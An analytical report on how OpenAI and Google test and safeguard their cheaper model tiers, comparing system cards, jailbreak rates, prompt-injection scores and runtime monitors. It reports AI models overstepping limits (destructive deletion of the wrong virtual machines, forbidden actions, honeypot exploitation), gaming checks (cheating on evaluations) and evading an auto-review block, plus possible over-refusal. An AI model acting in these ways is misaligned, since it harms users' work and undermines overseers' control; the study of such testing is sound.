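VentureBeat (2025) reported the scores for the full GPT-4.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.99 on the standard refusal test, 0.86 on a harder one, 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people and 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks. In January OpenAI had reported StrongReject scores of 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for o3-mini, counting only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If the hub used the same method, GPT-4.1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, the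 model it was meant to replace, which a comparison of their capabilities would not have shown.

GPT-4.1 mini probably reached more people than the full model. OpenAI had planned GPT-4.1 for developers only, but in May it gave the full model to paying ChatGPT subscribers and made mini the default small model for everyone, including free users. So within about a month, the public was using a small model that had no system card.

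OpenAI gave capability, not cost, as its reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. It faced some price pressure, since Google's cheapest models sold for about a quarter of GPT-4.1 mini's price, but the critics CyberScoop quoted had other complaints. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, responding to reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, accused AI companies of putting speed first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether to test fine-tuned models (existing models with some further training), but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped an earlier commitment to do so.

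### o3-mini and o4-mini

OpenAI published much more about its small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It released o3-mini about eleven weeks before the full o3, so it couldn't rely on results from the larger model.

The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests on a version of the model that OpenAI trained to help even with harmful requests, which show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, rated o3-mini Medium risk overall on the scale then in use. It rated the model Medium for persuasion, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy.

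Red teamers also attacked the model by hand, comparing anonymous answers from o3-mini, GPT-4o and o1, the large reasoning model of the time. They judged o3-mini about as safe as o1, with a win rate of 51.9% by their own ratings and 49.9% by an outside company's. The difference was clearer in a public jailbreaking contest, where attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1.

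Three months later, OpenAI (2025) concluded in a joint system card for o4-mini and the full o3 that neither reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Outside testers examined both models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do on its own, estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, and o4-mini tasks of about an hour and a quarter. Apollo Research tested for deception and Pattern Labs for hacking ability. American and British government institutes also had early access.

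Because both models took the same tests, the card gives an unusually clean comparison of behaviour.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harder refusal test | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Following the system message when the developer's conflicts with it | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Maths tutor that must not reveal the answer | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Declining to guess about people in photos, hard cases | 0.92 | 0.81 |
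| Wrong answers to factual questions (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The small model refused forbidden requests almost as reliably as the large one, but it was much worse at sticking to instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A shop or school that offers the public a small model depends on the model following this order. In the tutor test, a system message told the model not to reveal the answer to a maths question, and a simulated student tried to trick it into revealing the answer.

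OpenAI attributed these gaps to size, writing that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions and that they hallucinate more because they know less about the world. OpenAI had tested o4-mini alongside its flagship, and if size explains why o4-mini was still less safe in some respects, more testing alone would not have closed the gaps.

OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini in the same month. Both were cheaper versions of larger models, but o4-mini had a system card that included outside testing, while GPT-4.1 mini had no system card. The most likely explanation is that only o4-mini was close to the frontier.

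### GPT-5 mini and nano

The GPT-5 system card is mainly about gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT, and gpt-5-thinking, the large reasoning model. OpenAI put the standard safety results for three smaller models (gpt-5-thinking-mini, gpt-5-thinking-nano and gpt-5-main-mini) in an appendix. These results cover requests for forbidden content, a harder set based on real conversations, StrongReject jailbreaks and harmful requests that include an image.

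The main text compares the reasoning models on some other tests.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to red teamers' biology prompts | 0.921 | 0.936 | Not listed |
| Safe answers to biology prompts resembling real use | 0.957 | 0.968 | Not listed |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Factual questions answered wrongly | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

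On dangerous biology, mini was slightly safer than the flagship, gpt-5-thinking. Both small models also got fewer factual questions wrong than the flagship, but apparently because they answered far fewer. Right and wrong answers add up to 95% of questions for the flagship, 48% for mini and 42% for nano, and the models presumably declined the rest. Of the questions each model answered, the flagship got about 42% wrong, mini 54% and nano 74%. The small models were still an improvement on o4-mini, which answered nearly everything and got 75% of all questions wrong.

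Mini also beat the flagship at simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI gave each model 30 attempts at each of five scenarios. Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none, while mini solved one scenario in two of its 30 attempts. With hints, mini became the first model to solve a harder scenario that involved breaking into an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because mini tended to work longer on each attempt. Both models remained well short of the High threshold, but testers who had tried only the flagship would have underestimated what the cheaper model could do.

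The flagship model, gpt-5-thinking, received the most expensive human testing. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours trying to jailbreak it through the API. The research group FAR.AI spent another 80 hours on it, and participants in a public contest made 28,367 attempts. OpenAI's table of deception results lists only gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3.

According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI scanned conversations with gpt-5-thinking and mini for attempts to create a biological threat and had special rules for developers who used either model. Those passages do not mention nano. OpenAI may have considered nano too weak to need the same safeguards. Nano was also the cheapest tier, so a monitor would have taken the largest share of revenue there. The system card does not show which consideration mattered more.

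### GPT-5.4 mini

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March and added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini twelve days later, when it launched that model. The appendix covers difficult requests for forbidden content and long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also reports whether mini can change how it writes out its reasoning when told to, which might help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. The rest of the appendix covers dangerous capabilities.

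OpenAI treated the full GPT-5.4 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but placed GPT-5.4 mini below High in every category. This affects running costs because the flagship's safeguards for High cybersecurity capability included a fast classifier that picks out relevant conversations and a second model that decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI wrote that mini "received our full safety training, including for biological risk", but did not say which monitors check mini's conversations.

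A company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the lower classification, especially for a cheap model. That makes OpenAI's reasoning worth following closely.

OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A randomised trial then tested whether AI helped novices with virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group had the internet, and the other also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not been High. It also argued that GPT-5.4 mini was not High, because it had about the same biology knowledge as GPT-5.

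| Biology test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Mini, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.91% | 46.50% | 47.00% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 36.73% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 74.33% | 71.67% | 77.77% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 32.75% | 31.91% | 33.11% |

Mini scored below GPT-5 on three of the four tests. But OpenAI had tested GPT-5 largely without refusals, whereas mini had had safety training and sometimes declined to answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, mini scored above GPT-5 on three of the four. The differences are mostly small, so the claim that the two models are comparable seems reasonable.

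The trial is the more important evidence because it tested real laboratory work rather than quiz answers, but so few people finished the tasks that the result is imprecise. A wider analysis estimated the benefit of AI at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. GPT-5 also became available only partway through the trial, and OpenAI acknowledged that participants had weaker incentives than a real attacker. The trial supports OpenAI's decision but leaves considerable doubt about a model close to the threshold.

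The biology scores also suggest that mini refuses some dangerous material less often than the full GPT-5.4 does. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as correct raised the full model's score by 19 percentage points, from 65.0% to 83.8%, but raised mini's by only 6 points. The adjustment also includes answers where a model cheated, so it is only a rough measure of refusals.

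The appendix gives cybersecurity scores for mini but no argument for its lower classification. Mini solved 81% of a set of professional hacking challenges, compared with 88% for the flagship. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, the scores were 83% and 86%. OpenAI had based the flagship's High rating on these two tests and a third, simulated network attacks, in which the flagship passed 73% of scenarios. The appendix has no mini result for the third test. A poor result would justify the lower classification, because OpenAI requires strong results on all three tests before it considers a model High. Readers cannot check whether mini did poorly, and the previous mini had outperformed its flagship on simulated network attacks.

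Some of the flagship's behaviour tests are missing from the appendix as well. OpenAI reported how well the full GPT-5.4 resisted prompt injections, whether it avoided deleting users' work and whether it asked for confirmation before risky actions on a computer. It published no results from these tests for mini, although it promoted mini for operating computers and for working as a coding subagent. Mini scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, compared with 75.0% for the flagship, and a model that can operate a computer this well can also do damage with it. OpenAI may have run the missing tests on mini without publishing the results.

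The appendix reports no outside testing of mini either, although Apollo Research and the security company Irregular tested the full GPT-5.4. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had given outside testers both o3 and o4-mini.

### GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.4 mini and nano cited the same appendix for information about both models' safeguards, but the appendix only contains results for mini. OpenAI had published results from the standard tests for the earlier GPT-5 nano in an appendix.

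GPT-5.4 nano scored higher than GPT-5 mini on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test (52.4% against 45.7%), and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (46.3% against 38.2%). It was slightly worse at operating a computer through the screen (39.0% against 42.0%). OpenAI had published hacking and biology results for GPT-5 mini, but seven months later it released nano without any.

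OpenAI could reasonably infer that nano was below High because the stronger GPT-5.4 mini was. Developers who bought nano could also add their own checks. But to choose those checks, they would want to know how often jailbreaks work on nano and how often it follows malicious instructions in documents. Mini's scores are a poor guide to that because results can differ a lot between model sizes, as they did between o3 and o4-mini on conflicting instructions.

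The output price of OpenAI's nano model roughly tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, while OpenAI went from publishing a short list of safety results for the model to publishing none. Falling prices therefore do not explain the missing results.

OpenAI also published no safety evaluation of GPT-5.4 Pro, its most expensive tier, and critics objected. It had not repeated its safety tests for GPT-5's Pro version either. According to the GPT-5 card, that version was the same model as gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computing power for each answer, so OpenAI considered the existing results "strong proxies".

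That argument is fairly convincing for behaviour, since the same trained model will probably refuse much the same requests. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because extra computing power is meant to improve the answers, and OpenAI warns that longer runs or different methods could bring out abilities its tests missed. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, OpenAI could apply the flagship's High safeguards to it, but could not tell from the flagship's scores how much closer Pro comes to Critical, the next threshold up.

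OpenAI seems to have treated both Pro and nano as variants of a model it had already assessed. Thin margins are unlikely to be why it left out tests on Pro, which has the highest price of any tier.

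## GPT-5.6: one system card for three price tiers

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 nano in March 2026 without publishing any safety results for it. Its rough successor, Luna, has dozens of scores in the same system card as the flagship. OpenAI previewed that card in late June and published it in full on 9 July. In both versions, it rated Sol, Terra and Luna High for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, but none of them High for AI self-improvement.

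OpenAI had never before given a High rating to a smaller member of a model family. The rating followed from the test results. The new models passed three of OpenAI's four tests of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, each with a threshold based on human experts' scores. On troubleshooting virology experiments, all three models scored above 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Luna also solved more hacking challenges than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity in March, though fewer than GPT-5.5.

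The High rating obliged OpenAI to give Luna stronger safeguards, at a time when the model's output still cost $6 per million tokens.

### Which work covered which tier

| Published work | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing forbidden requests, in text and with images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting prompt injections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health advice and long conversations about mental health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
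| Avoiding destructive edits, asking before risky actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control over written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests for the Critical threshold in biology and cybersecurity | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning | Yes | No | No |
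| Assessments by five outside organisations | Yes | No | No |
| Topical classifier and reasoning monitor in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers that read internal activations in use | Yes | Yes | No |

For the tests, "No" means that OpenAI published no result. It may have run some of them without reporting them.

Most of the tests that covered every tier are cheap to repeat because they use a fixed set of prompts and an automatic grader. The work reported only for Sol, such as simulating real traffic or bringing in outside specialists, generally took more effort. A company might reserve its most expensive methods for its most capable model no matter what it charges for the others.

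OpenAI's cards are also fairly short by industry standards. Mowshowitz, reviewing the preview in *GPT-5.6* on the blog thezvi, found it light reading and noted that Anthropic's cards include a lot that OpenAI's leave out. The cheapest model had more documentation than the flagship in one respect, because OpenAI published a summary of Luna's training data but apparently none for Sol or Terra.

### The tests reported only for Sol

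Simulated deployment estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final answer, had Sol write a new one and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It said it was still extending the method and had used it only on Sol for this card. The method doesn't require a flagship, and a forecast for Luna would have been useful because OpenAI began making Luna the default for free users four weeks later.

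In another simulation, which used coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have destroyed someone's unsaved work. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause. Luna also works as a coding agent, but OpenAI published no equivalent result for it.

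OpenAI also tested whether a second model could detect misbehaviour by reading Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Monitors that read this reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only Sol's actions and final answers.

A related test of whether a model could hide its intentions asks the model to change how it writes its reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. When its reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, Sol followed such instructions in 1.3% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Terra's results were close to those of earlier models. OpenAI left Luna out without giving a reason. In March, before the price war, it had published results from this test for GPT-5.4 mini but not for nano, so it was already treating the bottom tier differently.

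Five outside organisations assessed Sol, and OpenAI published none of their results for Terra or Luna.

- METR found that Sol cheated so often on software tasks that it did not trust its own estimate of the model's abilities.
- Irregular saw Sol solve 19 of 197 challenges that involve finding new flaws in current products.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Sol attack a simulated company network. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.
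- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.
- Apollo Research found no evidence that Sol was substantially more likely than earlier models to scheme in a catastrophic way.

OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Terra and Luna because Sol had not reached it. That reasoning works for dangerous abilities but not for cheating. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's hacking tests, and nobody has published a comparable figure for Luna.

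### How the runtime safeguards work

All three models have the same basic filter for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which OpenAI describes in these steps:

1. A fast topical classifier scans the messages in every conversation and flags those that touch on these subjects.
2. A reasoning monitor, a slower model that OpenAI trained for the job, reads the flagged material and decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any.
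3. If the category is high-risk, the system blocks the answer.

Sol and Terra have additional classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Some of these classifiers serve as a second kind of topical classifier. On these two models, a conversation reaches the reasoning monitor if either the ordinary topical classifier or the activation classifier flags it.

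Activation classifiers can also act while the model is writing. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases.

Luna has only the ordinary topical classifier, an updated version of the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. If that classifier misses a dangerous request, the request never reaches the reasoning monitor. If each kind of classifier missed 10% of dangerous requests (an invented figure) and their errors were unrelated, Luna's first step would miss 10%, while Sol's, which uses both kinds, would miss 1%. Real classifiers tend to miss some of the same cases, so the true gap is probably smaller.

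In OpenAI's test on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the whole filter caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not report these figures by model, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Luna loses without the activation classifiers.

The results of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks are also hard to apply to Luna. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per hour) looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign. With the best jailbreak it found and blocking switched off, Sol kept almost all of its hacking ability and solved 83.0% of a set of security tasks. It solved 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards running and none after OpenAI improved them. A jailbreak that fails against Sol could still work against Luna, which has fewer classifiers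 to get past.

AISI tested the safeguards too. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported but did not say which model AISI had attacked.

### Capability or cost

OpenAI said it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities. This explanation is persuasive for cybersecurity. In a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4, Terra about as well as GPT-5.5, and Sol better than all of them. Luna has roughly the same filter as the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, although it is weaker at hacking.

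The explanation is less convincing for biology, where the three models performed more similarly. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Terra scored higher than Sol when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI gave no separate argument about biology for leaving the activation classifiers off Luna.

Another possible reason is the cost of building activation classifiers, which OpenAI has to train and tune separately for each model. The cost of each request is probably not the reason, because a classifier reads numbers the model has already produced and usually needs little extra computation. OpenAI released four versions of Luna between July and October, and a company on that schedule might decide that the work was not worth repeating for its weakest model.

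The three models rank in the same order by price and by capability, so either could explain the pattern. Terra adds a little evidence, because OpenAI kept the activation classifiers on it even though it cost half as much as Sol at launch.

The weaker models also serve as a fallback for the stronger ones. OpenAI estimated that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also block some legitimate work, so ChatGPT and Codex let users easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This is reasonable if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the job, but not if it is nearly as useful as the stronger one for that request, as may be true of some biology questions.

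### How the three models scored

Scores run from 0 to 1 in OpenAI's tests, and higher is better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Safe answers on biology with both good and harmful uses | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Resisting prompt injections in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
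| Safe answers to requests for gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Completing the task without overwriting data | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The models were practically equal on severe biology requests. Terra was the best at resisting prompt injections. About 5% of these attacks succeeded against Terra and about 10% against Luna, so a developer whose software reads unfamiliar web pages would have a reason to pay for Terra, the middle tier. Sol had the worst score on self-harm, even though OpenAI had tested it more than the other two.

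Luna did clearly worse than Sol at avoiding destructive edits, and OpenAI found that its larger models tend to make fewer factual errors. Avoiding either problem depends on a model's skill and knowledge as well as its alignment. A year earlier, OpenAI had attributed similar weaknesses in o4-mini to its small size.

Small differences in the scores mean little. For example, the published extremism scores are all consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If the set was that small, Sol's 0.962 and Luna's 0.981 would differ by one answer.

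OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes some results for GPT-5.6 Luna that were missing in July. One test involved auto-review, in which a second model checks a coding agent's commands, blocks unsafe ones and tells the agent not to try anything similar. At their highest reasoning settings, Sol tried to get around a block in 7.3% of runs and Luna in 4.3%.

The difference was much larger in a test that combined very hard hacking problems with a honeypot, a decoy the model was not supposed to attack. Sol tried to exploit the decoy in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Weaker hacking skills probably explain part of Luna's lower success rate, but Luna also made far fewer attempts.

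Luna, which had received less testing, behaved better than the flagship on both. Developers had been using it for almost eleven weeks when OpenAI published these results.

### What changed a week after the price cut

The July card came out three weeks before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, so the cut can't explain the gaps in Luna's coverage unless OpenAI was already planning the cut when it decided which tests to run.

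OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the card, came out on 6 August, a week after the price cut. It covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, but not Terra. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. If lower prices quickly led to less safety work, the August update might show it. The comparison is imperfect because the price cut was for developers, while the new Luna was for ChatGPT, which people can use for free.

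| Work on Luna | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings in biology and cybersecurity | Yes | Kept |
| Runtime safeguards | Two-stage filter | Same |
| Tests for users under 18 | None published | Six categories |
| Simulated network attacks | None published | 13 scenarios |
| Sets of prompts for factual errors | One | Three |
| Prompt injection | Two scores | A statement without a score |
| Destructive edits and asking before risky actions | Scores | None published |
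| AI self-improvement | Rated below High after testing | Tests not repeated |

The omissions in August mostly have explanations unrelated to price. OpenAI did not repeat the self-improvement tests because the new Sol was about as capable as the July version, which had been below the High level. It skipped one of the three biology tests for the Critical level because Sol had already fallen short on the other two and a majority decides the result. It also left out tests of destructive edits, which matter less for models released for ordinary chat. Most of these omissions also applied to Sol, so OpenAI was not singling out the cheap model.

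The exception is prompt injection, where OpenAI listed a score for Sol but none for Luna, stating only that Luna performed as well as earlier models in ChatGPT. A score would have been useful because Luna was about to answer free users' questions, often using web pages that an attacker might have written. But three days before the update, OpenAI had added a new kind of prompt-injection test for the GPT-5.6 models to the July card. The attacker in this test is GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to discover new attacks. OpenAI was therefore publishing more work on prompt injection in the week after the price cut, even though one table had no score for Luna.

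Luna's cybersecurity rating is the best evidence that the price cut did not weaken its safeguards. OpenAI set High thresholds on two cybersecurity tests. The new Luna met the threshold on one, a set of hacking challenges, but not on the other, CVE-Bench. It also passed only 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 10 of 12 for Sol. A week after cutting Luna's price by 80%, OpenAI could have used these weak results to argue for a lower rating and cheaper safeguards, but it kept both the rating and the safeguards. This was also the easy choice, since OpenAI had already built the safeguards and still had the July version of Luna in service.

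The new under-18 scores compare Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model it replaced. Luna improved from 0.635 to 0.810 on eating disorders and from 0.725 to 0.857 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. It fell from 0.937 to 0.927 on emotional reliance, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Scores fell, however, on deliberately difficult, long simulated conversations about self-harm. Luna scored 0.911, while the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.967, so the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 8.9%. The switch to a cheaper model may not explain the decline, since the new Sol scored slightly lower than Luna, at 0.901. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol's decline was statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch.

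Comparing Luna's July and August scores is less reliable. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings that ChatGPT uses, and it advises readers not to compare scores across cards. Luna's score fell from 0.946 to 0.937 on severe biology requests and rose from 0.585 to 0.865 on gore, so these results do not indicate a general decline.

### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September at half the input price of its predecessor. It covered Luna and GPT-6 Sol in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship. OpenAI again rated both smaller models High in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna.

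There was also an argument for a lower rating in biology. GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the four thresholds, compared with three for the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored 69.2% on tacit laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. GPT-6 Sol also passed only two, but OpenAI kept both models at High.

The published tests became broader again, as OpenAI included GPT-6 Luna in its tests of prompt injection, deception and respect for restrictions. GPT-6 Luna did not try to exploit the honeypot. When it found a message board where other AI agents seemed to invite it to break the rules, it neither replied nor did anything unauthorised, whereas GPT-6 Sol carried out a forbidden action in 11% of such cases. GPT-6 Luna also beat its predecessor on five of the six under-18 tests, although the October version later did much worse on emotional reliance.

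The tiers differed most in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attacks that AI attackers had designed to work on its earlier models, and measured how often each GPT-5.6 model refused to help.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
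| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, resisted these attacks far better than the previous generation's flagship, partly because the attacks targeted older models. But 27% of the severe biology attacks succeeded against Luna, about 15 times the rate for Astra. OpenAI also cautioned that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

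These figures are for the models without runtime safeguards, so Luna has to depend more on those safeguards than Astra does. But Astra has activation classifiers and Luna doesn't. Luna's weaker abilities partly offset this, since a successful jailbreak is less useful to an attacker.

OpenAI left out mostly the same tests as before the price cut. It again omitted Luna from the test of control over reasoning, explaining only that this was "in line with previous system cards". It simulated deployment on 50,319 coding tasks for GPT-6 Sol but not for Luna, and the appendix reports no outside assessment of either model. OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level tests. OpenAI kept documenting the lower tiers as prices fell, publishing two more updates on GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

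Astra did receive one expensive safeguard that the cheaper models lack. Whenever Astra uses tools, a monitor checks for misaligned behaviour, such as Astra exceeding its authority. OpenAI acknowledged that this comes at "significant compute cost". The safeguards that GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherited from GPT-5.6 don't include one. Such a monitor would take up a much larger share of Luna's revenue than of Astra's.

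Capability explains the difference at least as well as price does. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it developed working attacks for 31.5% of a set of recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Sol did so for 5.5% and GPT-6 Luna for none. Like Luna, Sol runs without the monitor, although its output costs 20 times as much. If a later Luna reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will have to decide whether to run the monitor on its cheapest model. That decision would be much better evidence of how price affects safeguards.

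## Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite: relying on tests of a larger model

Google has mostly sold its Gemini models in three tiers: Pro, the largest; Flash, which is cheaper and faster; and Flash-Lite, the cheapest. It publishes a model card for almost every release. But it reported a full set of severe-risk tests for only one of the eight Flash and Flash-Lite models in the table below. For most of the others, it relied on results from a larger model.

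Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the current version of the policy behind these tests. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

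| Small model | Card published | Model whose results Google relied on | Severe-risk tests reported for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | 2.5 Pro Preview | None |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | None |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | None |
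| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | None |

### What a full assessment involves

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how much work Google avoids by reusing results. To assess the risk from CBRN weapons, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and experts tried to extract information that would help an attacker more than a web search would. Outside groups ran their own tests. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices had help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

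In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google also tested the model's ability to manipulate people and to do machine learning research. It looked for early signs of misalignment risk by testing whether the model understood its own situation (3 of 11 challenges solved) and could act undetected (1 of 4).

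Google also reused test results for its flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, so the practice isn't confined to cheap models. It ran the full CBRN tests on an earlier version of the model and did only limited further testing on the final one. Outside groups also tested the earlier version. Under its framework, Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

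### How Google's argument changed

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) argued that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach any critical level because it was less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had not reached one. Google used the same reasoning, and again the words "less capable", in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026).

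In May 2026, Google stopped describing the smaller model as less capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) says the model "excels at agents and coding", but concludes that, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance relevant to severe risks. Google made the same argument in July for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The newer argument allows Flash to be somewhat better than Pro, so it works only if Pro is well below the critical level. Suppose the critical level in some domain is 100 points and the alert threshold is 80 (invented figures). If Pro scores 75 and Flash is at most 15 points better, Flash scores at most 90, which is below the critical level. If Pro scores 90, the same improvement could take Flash past the critical level, so Google would need to test Flash directly. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert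 threshold for cybersecurity, and Google cited this as its reason for running cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Both remained below the critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card published on the same day as the one for 3.6 Flash, relies on tests of the same Pro model but reports no separate cybersecurity test. Flash-Lite was weaker at command-line work, scoring 54.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 compared with 78.0% for 3.6 Flash, so Google had less reason to test it. Its output also cost a third as much, so either price or capability could explain the difference in testing, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

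### The Flash model that Google tested in full

Google assessed 3.7 Flash in every domain in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) doesn't give the reason, but the framework requires a new assessment after a material increase in performance, and 3.7 Flash was a large improvement on 3.6 Flash. It scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, up from 48.6% for 3.6 Flash, and 30.4% on a test of automating business tasks, up from 17.0%.

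Google also had no recent larger model whose tests it could rely on. Gemini 3.1 Pro was six months old, and according to Android Authority, 3.6 Flash was the company's smartest model until 3.7 Flash replaced it.

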